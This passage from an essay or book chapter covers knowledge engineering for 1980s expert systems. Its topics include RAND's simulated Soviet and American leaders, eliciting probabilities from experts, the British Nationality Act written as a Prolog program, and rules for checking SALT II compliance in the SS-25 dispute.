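The experts' style of thinking made more difference. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and often qualify what they say. The foxes forecast better, but a hedgehog's knowledge is probably easier to encode in a knowledge base. Hedgehogs give clear answers and apply the same principle to every case, so an engineer could easily assume that their tidy rules are good ones.

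Tetlock's questions were mostly about developments over months or years, so his results may not apply to what a leader does within a few hours. They are also less relevant to narrow technical tasks with frequent feedback, such as identifying a radar. But they are strong evidence against treating a respected expert's political rules as reliable predictions. Bolger (1995) suggests in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering* that, for tasks at which human experts are weak, a builder can support or replace their judgement with a method based on how people ought to reason. Even simple extrapolation would have done better than the experts on Tetlock's questions.

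### How RAND defined a leader

Because experts were lacking, RAND invented leaders and described each one as explicitly as possible. The Soviet models were called Ivans and the American ones Sams. Davis and two colleagues set out a procedure, which each of them had used separately, for defining a leader before writing any rules. An invented Soviet leader, Ivan Q, can illustrate the procedure.

The analyst first limits the kinds of war the model must cover. Most of the RSAC's early work assumed that war began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, especially Iran, and might then spread to Europe. Davis and colleagues warned that this framework was a poor fit for a war in which both superpowers sent troops to support opposing sides in the Middle East. Each might then plausibly believe it was responding to the other's aggression. Ivan Q will cover only the Iranian case.

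The analyst then writes a short essay about how the leader behaves and why. The reasons matter because they help the analyst decide what the leader would do in situations that the essay doesn't mention. Ivan Q's essay might read:

> Ivan Q wants northern Iran as a buffer. He thinks the Americans talk tougher than they act. He fears a war in Europe most, because he doubts his allies would fight. He will settle for part of what he wants once he is convinced the Americans mean to fight for the rest.

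Next comes a checklist of temperament. The full version has 20 attributes: two for flexibility, four for political orientation, four for style of fighting, and ten for how the leader sees his opponent and the allies on both sides. A shorter version has five. Some entries for Ivan Q could be:

| Attribute | Possible values | Ivan Q |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility of perception | Rigid, conservative, Bayesian, ahistorical | Conservative: he changes his mind slowly |
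| Expansionism | Status-quo, conservative, opportunistic, adventurous | Opportunistic |
| Use of nuclear weapons | Eight policies, from never using them to treating them like other weapons | No first use, but respond in kind |
| Risk | Risk-taking, pragmatic, risk-averse | Pragmatic |
| Perceived American commitment to Iran | Five levels, from sending no forces to using nuclear weapons to win | Sending no forces |

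The checklist is useful partly because it exposes contradictions. Suppose the analyst had first marked Ivan Q's perceptions as rigid. A rigid leader never changes his view of the Americans, so he could never become convinced that they meant to fight, and the last sentence of the essay would be meaningless. The analyst would then have to change either the checklist entry or that sentence.

Each political and fighting attribute also has a priority, which is used when attributes conflict. For example, Ivan Q might be committed to defending East Germany with nuclear weapons if conventional ones fail, yet also have a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. If NATO troops were winning there, these two attributes would conflict. The model considers a nuclear plan if the commitment has the higher priority, and otherwise looks for a conventional one.

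The analyst then fills in a matrix of escalations. The RSAC listed 17 situations, from Soviet preparations for an invasion of Iran to an all-out intercontinental nuclear war. Each row is a situation the leader might be in, and each column is one he might move to. A plus means escalation, a minus means de-escalation, and a zero means staying at the same level. In Ivan Q's row for a conventional war with the Americans in Southwest Asia, the analyst enters a minus under ending the war and a zero under continuing it. The analyst leaves the cell for a blockade of Berlin blank because Ivan Q is afraid of fighting in Europe.

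Most of the 289 cells are blank at this stage, which means only that the analyst can safely leave those moves until later. Davis and colleagues thought that almost any leader should use nuclear weapons, or end the war, under some circumstances, whatever the first version of the matrix contained.

Decision trees add the leader's own expectations of how events will unfold. The summary of the method puts this step after the matrix, but the detailed account puts it before. Ivan Q's tree for Iran begins with his invasion. If the Americans stay away, he takes the north and offers a ceasefire. If they send troops to the region but not into Iran, he does the same, only faster. If they enter Iran, he stops short of their positions and negotiates. The tree has no branch for an American attack on Soviet ships in the Pacific because he hasn't thought of it. This omission is acceptable because the tree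 is supposed to show what he expects, and events in the simulation may surprise him.

By now the analyst should be able to write down some guiding principles. Three for Ivan Q might be:

1. Ending the war is acceptable once Soviet troops hold northern Iran.
2. Never attack in Europe to relieve pressure in Iran.
3. Use nuclear weapons only after the other side has used them.

The last step is to turn these into rules that the program can run. The first principle might lead to the rule "If American troops are fighting in Iran and Soviet troops hold northern Iran, then seek a ceasefire." The program also needs rules for what counts as "fighting" and "hold". While writing them, the analyst may notice that nobody has decided what Ivan Q does if his troops hold only half of the north. Davis and colleagues proposed that if the analyst constantly has to rethink the leader while writing the rules,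 the preparation in the earlier steps was not good enough.

They advised doing the preparation quickly, because most of the benefit comes early. The main benefit is coherence, which separate rules from different specialists would probably lack. But a coherent modeled leader can still be unrealistic. An analyst imagined everything about Ivan Q, and real leaders are sometimes inconsistent. The RSAC's models also left out short-term and personal political pressures, which Davis and colleagues acknowledged could dominate decisions in more ordinary crises and wars.

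### Asking for the probability of a nuclear event

Some systems need probabilities as well as descriptions, such as the chance that a terrorist group will explode a nuclear weapon or that a conventional war will become nuclear. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, both times in 1945. That is too few cases to calculate a useful frequency, so people have to estimate these probabilities.

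One way to define such a probability is by the bets an expert would accept. In an example from Booker, an expert gives a 90% chance of a terrorist attack on the United States within three months. He should be willing to stake 90 cents to receive a dollar if the attack happens, or 10 cents to receive a dollar if it doesn't. If he believes the chance is 90%, his expected profit on the first bet is 0.9 × 10 cents − 0.1 × 90 cents = 0, and he also expects to break even on the second. If he secretly believes it is 50%, he expects to lose 40 cents on the first bet and should refuse it. The method is much less persuasive for a nuclear war, because few people would care about collecting a dollar afterward.

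Experts also make obvious errors with probabilities. One might give an event a 5% chance of happening and later a 90% chance of not happening, which leaves 5% unaccounted for. Experts do worse with very small probabilities, because hardly anyone has a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in ten million. Booker therefore advises against asking for probabilities unless the expert is used to them. Odds, rankings and comparisons are often easier. An expert who can't estimate the probability of an accidental launch may still be confident that it is less likely than a deliberate one. Experts have the same difficulty with certainty factors.

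She also recommends asking experts for a range, although they tend to make it too narrow. A range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the right answer may be only a half or a third as wide as it should be.

Breaking a question into parts usually helps. Booker compares this to estimating a household budget, where adding up rent, food and other items gives a better total than a single guess. She describes two experts who both think nuclear use within ten years is likely, one because he expects terrorism and the other because he expects a war between states. To use invented numbers, the first might give terrorism 25% and war 5%, and the second the reverse. If the two risks are independent, both totals are about 29%, since 1 − (0.75 × 0.95) = 0.2875, but the experts would probably recommend very different policies.

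A survey associated with US Senator Richard Lugar, published in 2005, shows what can happen without such precautions. Respondents estimated the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world in the next ten years, and the 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100%. According to Booker, the mean was 31%, the median was between 20 and 29%, and the most common answers were between 1 and 9%. The question did not define an attack or specify who might carry it out, so some of the spread may have come from people interpreting it differently. No such attack took place in the following decade, which proves the answer of 100% wrong but is only weak evidence that 5% was a better estimate than 40%.

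### When experts disagree

A builder with answers this far apart can average them, choose one expert, or keep the different views as rival models.

Averaging is easiest when the answers are numbers. Booker thinks equal weights are the simplest solution unless there is a good reason, and a good method, for preferring some experts. If unequal weights are necessary, she would rather get them from the experts' peers than from the analyst or the decision-maker. Roger Cooke, a specialist in expert judgement, favours calibrating experts through training and tests. Booker doubts that this can work for nuclear deterrence, because calibration needs the immediate, frequent and relevant feedback that weather forecasters get every day.

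An average can also count the same opinion more than once, because analysts who learned about Soviet strategy from the same teacher are not independent sources. Averaging makes little sense for rules. If one specialist expects Ivan Q to attack American troops and another expects him to withdraw, the midpoint might be a small attack that neither expects.

Using one expert avoids that problem and saves time. The rules are more likely to fit together, and the engineer has to learn only one person's vocabulary. Relying on one expert may be fine for a narrow task that other specialists can check. In a model of a foreign leader, however, it hides disagreement among experts from the user, who sees one confident answer. An engineer may also prefer an expert who is available and easy to interview, though these qualities have little to do with whether the expert is right.

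The RSAC kept rival models, which was sensible because reviewers could disagree about whether a model was realistic. One reviewer called Ivan K, a simulated Soviet leader, "mealy-mouthed" and unlike any Soviet leader the Americans would meet in a crisis, while others found the model very realistic. Davis and colleagues did not have to settle the dispute, because they could build another Ivan that reflected the critic's view. They still built one model at a time so that each would be coherent.

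Rival models can also make a disagreement more precise. Two analysts may have argued for years about whether Soviet leaders would use nuclear weapons. When they write the rules for their models, they may find that they agree it could happen in a particular situation and differ only over how plausible that situation is.

Rival models take a lot of work and can seem to cover more possibilities than they do. Five Ivans and five Sams produce 25 pairings for every scenario, and somebody has to interpret the results. The models do not come with probabilities, so a user may give an eccentric Ivan as much attention as a likely one. They may also share a mistake, particularly if the same small group of Americans wrote all the Ivans. Even so, rival models are the best of the three methods for studying leaders' decisions, because the disagreement is often the most important thing the specialists know.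 Averaging is better for a narrow numerical question once the experts have agreed on what it means, though even then Booker thinks a decision-maker would be better served by seeing the full range of answers.

### Who should write the rules

Davis agreed with most of what he had learned from AI but disagreed that a project needs a specialist knowledge engineer. In his experience, pure AI experts supplied excellent ideas and were useful consultants, but the people who built the system had a deep interest in the subject and no particular background in AI or computer science. They studied AI techniques, immersed themselves in the problem and became knowledge engineers in practice, working closely with programmers. He advised other projects to consider training such people before spending a long time looking for a "precertified" engineer.

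He thought a large system needed both an expert's rules and, from the start, a theory of the subject, such as an account of how a national leadership reaches a decision. Without that theory, nobody could tell which situations the rules failed to cover. He also noticed that people tended to believe a moderate number of tidy rules could capture any expertise except their own.

His other reason came from running the project. The RSAC brought together AI researchers, programmers, political scientists, retired officers, historians, economists and others. They argued about programming languages, diagrams, and whether decision rules should be complete or improvised. They sometimes took months to realize that they had misunderstood each other. A builder who already knows the subject removes at least one source of such misunderstandings.

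Davis was describing a single project, and as a physicist he had some reason to favor amateurs in AI. The RSAC also never compared the two kinds of engineer by having each build the same model. Experience in business was more mixed than the textbooks implied. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff proposed that elicitation could be fairly simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. A specialist engineer may do well with a cooperative expert on a narrow subject, as in some monitoring work.

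An experiment by Burton and colleagues gives Davis some support. They put people who knew nothing about a subject through knowledge elicitation as if they were experts, and these people built plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. An engineer who also knows nothing about the subject may therefore be unable to tell real expertise from sensible guesses. The danger is greater in nuclear strategy, because there are few results to check the guesses against later.

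An interviewer who knows the subject well may instead hear his own opinions in an expert's answers, or stop asking for reasons because they seem obvious. Booker's solution is to use two interviewers, one who knows the subject and one who knows elicitation, and have each train the other beforehand. This costs more, but it deals with both weaknesses and would have been practical for a project of the RSAC's size.

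A language model could now do part of the interviewing, or draft rules from the transcript. The experiment with ignorant subjects is a reason for caution, because a model trained on a great deal of writing about the Cold War can produce plausible rules without using anything the official said. A simple test would be to have the model write one set of rules before the interview and another after it, then ask other specialists which set came later. If they couldn't tell, the interview probably added very little.

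## Turning treaty knowledge into rules

A treaty should be easier to turn into rules than an official's experience, because governments have already agreed on its text. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, thought that the problem of knowledge elicitation almost disappeared for legislation. The engineer can work from the text, and anyone can check a rule against the clause behind it.

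Allan Din presented ARMCO-1, an expert system for nuclear arms control, in 1987, but SIPRI's public summary of the book gives only the program's name and subject. It doesn't describe the program's inputs, rules or advice, or any limits Din saw in it. A program with that name could have compared treaty proposals, checked compliance or calculated the balance of forces. The nationality program is a better model because its builders published their rules and described their mistakes.

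### A statute as a program

The British Nationality Act 1981 created several new classes of citizenship and was controversial. A group at Imperial College London chose it for an experiment because it was fairly self-contained and had no case law yet. In July and August 1983, Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages without expert legal help. The group used Prolog, a logic-based programming language that works by backward chaining.

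The Act begins with people born in the United Kingdom. Its first subsection comes down to three rules:

1. If a person was born in the United Kingdom on or after 1 January 1983, and a parent qualified on the date of birth, then the person is a British citizen.
2. If a parent was a British citizen on that date, then the parent qualified.
3. If a parent had settled in the United Kingdom by that date, then the parent qualified.

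To decide whether a man called Peter is a citizen, the program asks when and where he was born and who his father is, then works out the father's citizenship. The Act defines "settled" in a later section, so the program replaces the word with the conditions in that definition.

The group's first version of these rules was incomplete. The Act's third subsection covers children who are not citizens under the first two, so the rules also had to record when each person became a citizen and under which section. A later section allows a child to become legitimate when the parents marry. A man could therefore become a child's father, in the Act's sense, years after the birth, so the group had to change every rule that mentioned a parent. Sergot and colleagues admitted that once there were hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy depended largely on luck.

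Negation caused a subtler problem. Prolog treats a statement as false if it can't prove it, a convention called negation as failure. This works well for exceptions. If nothing shows that an exception applies to Peter, the program treats it as not applying. But under the Act, an abandoned newborn counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". When nobody knows who the parents are, a simple Prolog rule can't prove that either of them qualified, so it fails to recognize the baby as a citizen, even though the baby should be presumed a citizen under the Act. The group couldn't find a fully satisfactory general solution, and had the program put some of these questions to the user.

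Vague terms were easier to handle, because the program left them undecided. The Act requires some applicants to be of good character but doesn't define the term, so the program could answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Where the Act gave a minister discretion, the group wrote one rule for the normal case and another that applied only if the minister had chosen to use it. Both methods leave the judgement with a person and show the user where it is needed.

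The working version had about 150 rules and ran on a small microcomputer. The group estimated that the complete Act would need about 500. They tested the program on only a limited number of real and imaginary people and never meant it to become a working service. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program*, a 2022 assessment, calls it a proof of concept. In January 1984 the group showed it to Home Office officials who had helped to draft the Act, and discussed with them using such programs to test rules before they become law. Treaty negotiators could likewise use one to find out what a draft clause would allow before they sign the treaty.

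Unlike the Act, which mostly defines a status that a person can acquire, an arms control treaty mostly lists things that states promise not to do. In *The Treatment*, a later paper on negation, Robert Kowalski of the Imperial College group suggested handling prohibitions as integrity constraints, which are conditions that the stored facts must never break. A compliance program built this way would raise an alarm when the recorded facts conflicted with a prohibition, without having to prove that a missile test was legal.

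### SALT II's definition of a new missile

SALT II's limit on new missiles seems well suited to this method. Article IV, in the State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), allowed each side to flight-test and deploy only one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which had to be light. Every other ICBM had to belong to a type that had flown by 1 May 1979.

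A missile counted as new if it differed from existing types in the number of stages or in whether any stage used liquid or solid fuel. It also counted as new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent. Throw-weight is roughly the combined weight of the reentry vehicles that carry the warheads, the devices that aim and release them, and the decoys and other aids for getting past defences.

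A small compliance adviser could represent the limit with five rules:

1. If a missile has a different number of stages from an older type, or a different kind of propellant in any stage, then it differs from that type.
2. If its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight is more than 5 per cent above or below the older type's, then it differs from that type, unless rule 3 applies.
3. If a weight is lower only because the missile carries fewer reentry vehicles or decoys than the older type did in tests, then ignore the reduction.
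4. If a missile differs from every type that had flown by 1 May 1979, then it is a new type.
5. If a state has tested more than one new type, or a heavy new type, then report a breach.

A single word can change which missiles these rules count as new. If the engineer wrote "any type" instead of "every type" in rule 4, almost every missile would count as new, because a small missile always differs from a large one. Rule 2 has to join the differences with "or". In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet compliance, and the fact sheet published by the Reagan Library (1984) describes a new type as differing by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch-weight "and" throw-weight. An engineer who worked from that summary might require all four differences. A missile with 50 per cent more throw-weight but the same length would then not count as new. A language model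 drafting rules from the summary could make the same mistake, so someone should check each rule against the treaty itself.

Writing the rules also exposes ambiguities in the text. The 5 per cent could be a share of the old missile's value or the new one's. An increase from 1,000 to 1,051 kilograms is 5.1 per cent of the old weight but 4.9 per cent of the new one. The definition also leaves unclear whose earlier missiles count. Read literally, it might let the Soviet Union build a copy of an American missile without using up its allowance, which is surely not what the negotiators meant. An engineer can settle both points sensibly, but should record the choices because the other government may choose differently.

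The adviser could also repeat the abandoned baby mistake. Suppose the Soviet Union hides a missile's throw-weight, and the missile's other measurements match those of an older type. Rule 2 can't show a difference, so under negation as failure the program would conclude that there is none and that the missile is legal. The adviser therefore needs a third answer, "not enough information", for every measurement, and should tell the user which measurement is missing.

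### The dispute over the SS-25

In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a missile that the Americans called the SS-24, which it declared to be its one permitted new type. Early in 1983 it began testing another, the SS-25, which had a single warhead and travelled on a truck. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the Soviet government claimed the SS-25 was a permissible modernization of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. The Soviet news agency Tass made the same argument in a statement that the Los Angeles Times quoted in *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

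The American government rejected this claim with growing confidence. Reagan's 1984 report called the SS-25 a "probable violation" and said the evidence was somewhat ambiguous. In October 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called its deployment "an unquestionable violation", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. That December the White House's secret directive *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) cited convincing evidence from nearly three years of tests and dropped the word "probable".

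The main American argument was about throw-weight, which the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put at 50 per cent more for the SS-25 than for the SS-13. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. The adviser applies the same rules to whichever figures the user enters and cannot determine which figures are right, so it reports a breach with the American figures and none with figures that support Akhromeyev.

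It can at least show how wrong the American estimates would have to be for the Soviet claim to be true. Suppose the Americans estimated 1,000 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,500 for the SS-25. The Soviet claim would still hold if the true figures were 1,200 and 1,260, because the second is exactly 5 per cent more than the first. The American estimate would then be about 17 per cent too low for one missile and 19 per cent too high for the other. Two errors of that size in opposite directions are possible. An analyst who knows how the estimates were made could judge how likely they are, which is a more useful question for officials than whether they trust the Soviet Union.

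The Soviet argument also made another provision relevant. If the SS-25 was an existing type with one reentry vehicle and a device for aiming it, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. This rule was meant to stop a state from testing a missile with one small warhead and a lot of spare capacity, then quickly adding more warheads. The 1984 report argued that the SS-25 would break the rule even if the Soviet account of its origins was correct, although data were available from only one test.

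An adviser can reason in the same way by assuming first that the missile is new and then that it is old. If it is new, the Soviet Union has tested one new type too many. If it is old, its reentry vehicle is too light, at 500 kilograms or 47 per cent of the 1,060-kilogram throw-weight. Lawyers often argue like this, and a program can do it without omitting a case.

The program must also identify what kind of commitment the state has broken. The Reagan administration held that both countries had a legal duty not to defeat the unratified treaty's purpose until 1981, when the United States made clear that it would not ratify. After that, each side had only a political commitment to respect the limits as long as the other did. The SS-25 tests began in 1983, so a program that labeled them a "treaty violation" would overstate even the American case.

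### How a measurement becomes a verdict

The 5 per cent rule is exact but relies on inexact measurements. The Soviet Union didn't disclose its missiles' specifications, so American analysts calculated them from observations of test flights and from telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground.

Suppose the older missile's throw-weight is exactly 1,000 kilograms, which puts the limit at 1,050. Analysts estimate the newer missile's throw-weight at 1,060, with a standard error of 50. A plain rule compares 1,060 with 1,050 and reports a violation. But the estimate is only 10 kilograms, or 0.2 standard errors, above the limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, and the analysts had no reason beforehand to expect one weight more than another, there is only about a 58 per cent chance that the true value exceeds 1,050 and the reported violation is real.

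Uncertainty about the older missile weakens the result further. If its weight also has a standard error of 50 kilograms, and the two errors are independent, the chance falls to about 55 per cent. Akhromeyev's complaint that the Americans were wrong about the SS-13 was therefore relevant, whether or not it was true.

Even if each test gave an independent estimate and the average stayed at 1,060, analysts would need 68 tests to be 95 per cent sure that the missile was over the limit. They would also have to assume that their method had no consistent bias, since repeating a biased measurement doesn't correct it. An estimate of 1,500 with the same standard error would give the same confidence after one test, unless the method was badly wrong. The rule therefore works much better for large differences than for small ones, though the treaty treats differences of 6 per cent and 50 per cent in the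 same way.

A better advisory system would report the probability of a violation and let officials choose how much certainty an accusation requires. The 1984 report already graded its findings, stating that the Soviet Union was violating some agreements, had "almost certainly" violated another, and had "probably" violated or was "likely" to have violated others. But it gave no numbers for these terms. An engineer would have to ask officials whether "likely" began at 55 or 75 per cent, and they might find that they had meant different things by it.

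### Certainty factors and double counting

Builders who had no standard errors often used certainty factors. When two rules supported the same conclusion, the medical program MYCIN combined their factors, *a* and *b*, with the formula *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). Suppose two reports support the conclusion that a missile is new, one with a factor of 0.6 and the other with 0.5. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 to certainty. The second closes half of that gap, adding 0.2, so the combined factor is 0.8. The order of the reports doesn't affect the total, which can never exceed 1.

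The formula is reasonable only if the reports are separate pieces of evidence. Suppose both rely on one intercepted telemetry signal, which one agency analysed and another summarized more cautiously. The summary adds no evidence, so the factor should stay at 0.6, but the program still calculates 0.8. If five offices each passed on the original finding with a factor of 0.6, the program would give the violation a factor of 0.99, which is close to certainty, on the basis of a single signal.

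This could easily happen in monitoring, because many offices wrote reports about the same few sources. The error can also be hidden inside the rules. The two American charges against the SS-25, that it was a new type and that its reentry vehicle was too light, both depended on its throw-weight. In the example with a reentry vehicle of 500 kilograms, an overestimate of the throw-weight would make the missile appear to violate both rules. If the true throw-weight were 1,000 kilograms, neither charge would hold. A program that treated the charges as independent signs of Soviet cheating would count one measurement twice.

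Bayesian reasoning lets the builder account for reports that copy one another. The builder starts with the probability of a violation before the reports arrive, then estimates how much more likely each report would be if there were a violation than if there were none. Suppose the initial probability that a missile is new, and therefore violates the treaty, is 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. The first report is four times as likely if the missile is new, so the odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. If the second report is independent and three times as likely if the missile is new, the odds rise to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. But if the second report merely copies the first, then once the first has arrived, the second is equally likely whether or not the missile is new, so the builder multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

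In an intermediate case, a second analyst might use the same signal but do her own calculation, which could catch an arithmetic mistake but not a fault in the recording. Her report might multiply the odds by 1.5 and bring the probability to 60 per cent. Certainty factors have no natural way to represent this partial overlap.

The Bayesian method doesn't detect double counting by itself. A builder who wrongly assumes that the reports are independent will get 75 per cent, and may trust that figure more because the mathematics is respectable. The method also requires more numbers. To describe every possible connection among ten yes-or-no reports, an expert would have to supply 1,023 probabilities assuming a violation and another 1,023 assuming compliance. Nobody could estimate that many sensibly, so the builder has to decide which connections matter and ignore the rest.

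Even without double counting, certainty factors cause a problem if a builder confuses them with probabilities. Suppose two independent measurements each give 1,060 kilograms with a standard error of 50, so that each alone implies a 58 per cent chance of a violation. If the builder enters 0.58 twice as a certainty factor, the formula returns 0.82. The correct figure, found by averaging the measurements, is only 61 per cent, because the average is still just above the limit.

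The compliance adviser should use ordinary statistics for weights and lengths, and rules for the legal definitions. Each report should be labeled with its original source so that the program can group reports with the same origin and count only the strongest. An agency may share a conclusion but keep its source secret, in which case the program should warn the user that two reports may not be independent.

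### Terms that don't fit into rules

Several phrases in SALT II sound equally vague, but the ones the negotiators defined more fully are much easier to program.

| Treaty phrase | What the State Department text adds | What a rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Normal deployment requirements" for missiles at a launch site | One missile at each launcher | Count the missiles |
| "Normal construction schedule" | One consistent with each side's past or present practices | Compare construction rates, after someone chooses the years and the margin |
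| A future bomber "similar or superior" to current heavy bombers in its mission | The two governments are to agree on the criteria later | Ask whether they have agreed |

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, was harder to turn into rules for a different reason. The two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A program can count the tests that seem to exceed 150 kilotons and apply a definition of "slight" if someone supplies one, but whether a breach was unintended depends on the yield the bomb's designers expected.

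The most troublesome phrase concerned encryption. SALT II allowed a state to encrypt its telemetry except when this impeded verification. According to the Washington Post, American officials under both Carter and Reagan conceded that deciding when encryption impeded verification was a "judgment call". Missiles usually transmitted on 40 to 60 channels, and the treaty didn't specify which had to remain readable.

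An engineer might propose a rule such as "If the state encodes a channel that is necessary for calculating throw-weight, then it has impeded verification." Someone would then have to list the necessary channels. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter by the physicist Allan Krass, explains why the Americans were unwilling to list them. Soviet representatives reportedly asked the Americans to describe the data they needed and what they thought the Soviet Union was hiding. A full answer would have revealed how American intelligence worked and what it couldn't do.

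The United States could have kept such a rule in a secret knowledge base, which would have made its judgements more consistent from one test to the next. But it would have been odd to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking a standard it had never seen.

Negotiators may also leave a term vague on purpose. None of the treaties defined "national technical means", although verification depended on them. Krass points out that this saved the two sides a long argument and left room for new technology, but led to later disputes. A knowledge engineer who insists on a definition may reopen a question that the governments agreed not to settle. The nationality program's method is safer here. The adviser can report that a state is in compliance if its encryption does not impede verification, and let an official decide whether it does.

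Even a clear breach doesn't show why a state committed it. Krass distinguishes six kinds of supposed violation, ranging from deliberate cheating for military advantage, through negligence and honest differences of interpretation, to misread evidence on the accuser's side. A rule could sort cases into these groups only if the user already knew the other government's motives. Krass thought Soviet encryption might be a response to American actions, a result of quarrels among the Soviet leaders, or an attempt to push the United States into ratifying SALT II. He doubted that it was a cover for cheating on the limit on new missiles, since hiding one violation behind a more obvious one would have been remarkably clumsy. An expert system could list these explanations, but the facts about a missile test would give it little basis for choosing among them.

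Judging how much a violation matters is harder still. In *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), the Federation of American Scientists argued that the Soviet Union was exploiting loopholes and that few of the charges, if any, could be proven. It thought the charges would matter little strategically even if they were all true. SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985, so the Soviet Union could gain at most a few years' head start on a second missile. The Federation added that many American defence specialists welcomed a mobile missile of this kind. The usual reason is that a missile that is hard to destroy gives its owner less cause to fire early in a crisis.

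The White House directive took almost the opposite view. It said that all deliberate violations were equally important in a fundamental sense, because they cast doubt on the Soviet commitment to arms control. It acknowledged that some had little military significance on their own, but said they could set precedents for worse violations or become serious in combination.

An engineer could turn each of these positions into rules. One set might rate the SS-25 breach as minor because the missile hardly changed the military balance, and the other might rate it as serious because ignoring it would encourage more violations. Both sets could use the same throw-weight, 5 per cent limit and finding of a breach. As with rival models of a leader, it would be better to show officials both results and the assumption behind each, especially the White House's assumption that the Soviet Union would treat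 American silence as permission. Nothing in the treaty could confirm that prediction of how Soviet leaders would behave.

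## Modelling leaders' decisions in a nuclear crisis

The RSAC had to predict what a Soviet leader would do if NATO exploded a nuclear weapon over Eastern Europe, without anything like the agreed text that a treaty adviser can start from. Its methods for doing this changed considerably during the 1980s.

### From stored cases to readable rules

William Jones and James Gillogly built the original Red Agent, which played the Soviet Union in the demonstration of January 1981. The program treated every situation as a point in a fifteen-dimensional space, with dimensions including the location and level of the conflict. The builders had specified what the Soviet Union should do at a fairly small number of points. When a new situation came up, the program found the nearest of these points and took the action stored there.

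It used ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A wider war and a weaker alliance, for example, have no natural common unit, so the builders had to scale the dimensions by judgement.

An invented example with two dimensions shows how scaling can change the predicted decision. Suppose the program scores the level of fighting and the warning signs of NATO escalation from 0 to 10, and stores two cases. In the first, fighting is at 5 and warning at 1, and the Soviet Union presses on. In the second, fighting is at 9 and warning at 6, and it offers a ceasefire. A new crisis scores 6 for fighting and 5 for warning. Its distance is √(1² + 4²) = 4.1 from the first case and √(3² + 1²) = 3.2 from the second, so the program predicts a ceasefire offer. If the builders halve the warning scores, the distances become 2.2 and 3.0, and the program predicts that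 the Soviet Union will press on.

Davis, who took over the programme later that year, called this Red Agent "essentially a black box". A user could find out which stored case was nearest, but this did not explain why the decision made sense. The stored cases also covered very few of the possible situations, since even with only two values per dimension there would be 32,768 combinations. Still, the program made plausible decisions quickly, which was what the sponsors needed to see.

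The RSAC also demonstrated the Scenario Agent in 1981. James Dewar, William Schwabe and Thomas McNaugher wrote it to determine whether countries such as Britain and France would join a war or cooperate with a superpower. Its rules were in ROSIE, a RAND programming language that resembled English. Users could view the rules and change them during a session.

Davis described its logic as "at least superficially transparent", and the qualification was deserved. He later complained that some colleagues were emotionally attached to English-like code that was clear line by line but opaque as a whole. A reader can understand every line of such code and still not know which lines determine whether France goes to war.

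ROSIE was also slow. Norman Shapiro, Mark LaCasse and Edward Hall therefore developed a more specialized language called ABEL, later RAND-ABEL. It translated the rules into C, a much faster language, and Davis estimated that it ran 500 to 1,000 times faster than the original ROSIE. Davis and colleagues wanted results within seconds, so that analysts could try a change and see its effect before losing their train of thought.

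One published RAND-ABEL rule reads:

> If NATO-is-mobilizing Then Let Strategic-warning be Eur-gen-conv

"Eur-gen-conv" stands for a general conventional war in Europe. This Ivan therefore treats NATO's mobilization as a warning of such a war. The rule is simple, but without it or a similar one, mobilization would not affect the leader's view of strategic warning. Each prototype leader of 1986 was about 4,000 lines long.

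Analysts could also write rules as tables, with conditions on the left and the decision on the right. The program reads down the table and stops at the first row whose conditions all hold. A dash means the condition doesn't matter. A table lets a reader compare twenty decisions at a glance, which is very difficult with twenty separate sentences, though admirers of English-like code saw the tables as a step backward.

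### What the leader leaves to others

By 1986 the simulation had four main parts. The Red and Blue Agents played the Soviet Union and the United States, the Green Agent (the renamed Scenario Agent) played other countries, and the Force Agent calculated the fighting. The model leader, which the RSAC called the National Command Level, was the top layer of the Red or Blue Agent. Below it were a global command, roughly equivalent to the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, and commands for individual theatres of war. *Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models* (Schwabe, 1985) describes these lower levels, which also ran on readable rules.

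The leader's main job was to choose a war plan. A RAND note on the military side of the games introduced these "analytic war plans" as the range of strategies available to the two Agents. A plan sets out what each command should do in each phase of a campaign, with branches for foreseen events. It also has bounds, conditions that make the plan invalid. For example, NATO's use of nuclear weapons might invalidate a plan for a conventional invasion of West Germany.

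While events stay within the bounds, the military commands carry on and the leader program stays inactive. When events break a bound, the lower commands activate the leader program. Davis based this design partly on research on organizations, particularly the work of the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Large organizations mostly follow set procedures and make small adjustments, without routinely reconsidering their overall goal. A simulation in which generals constantly reconsidered the whole war would therefore be less realistic.

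Analysts had to write every plan in advance, because the AI of the time could invent sensible strategies only for simple problems. A model leader could make a surprising choice but could not generate a new option. Davis and colleagues tried to reduce this weakness by asking for the library to include controversial plans as well as standard ones. They had noticed that real leaders also struggle to get a good range of options from their staffs.

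### How the model leader reaches a decision

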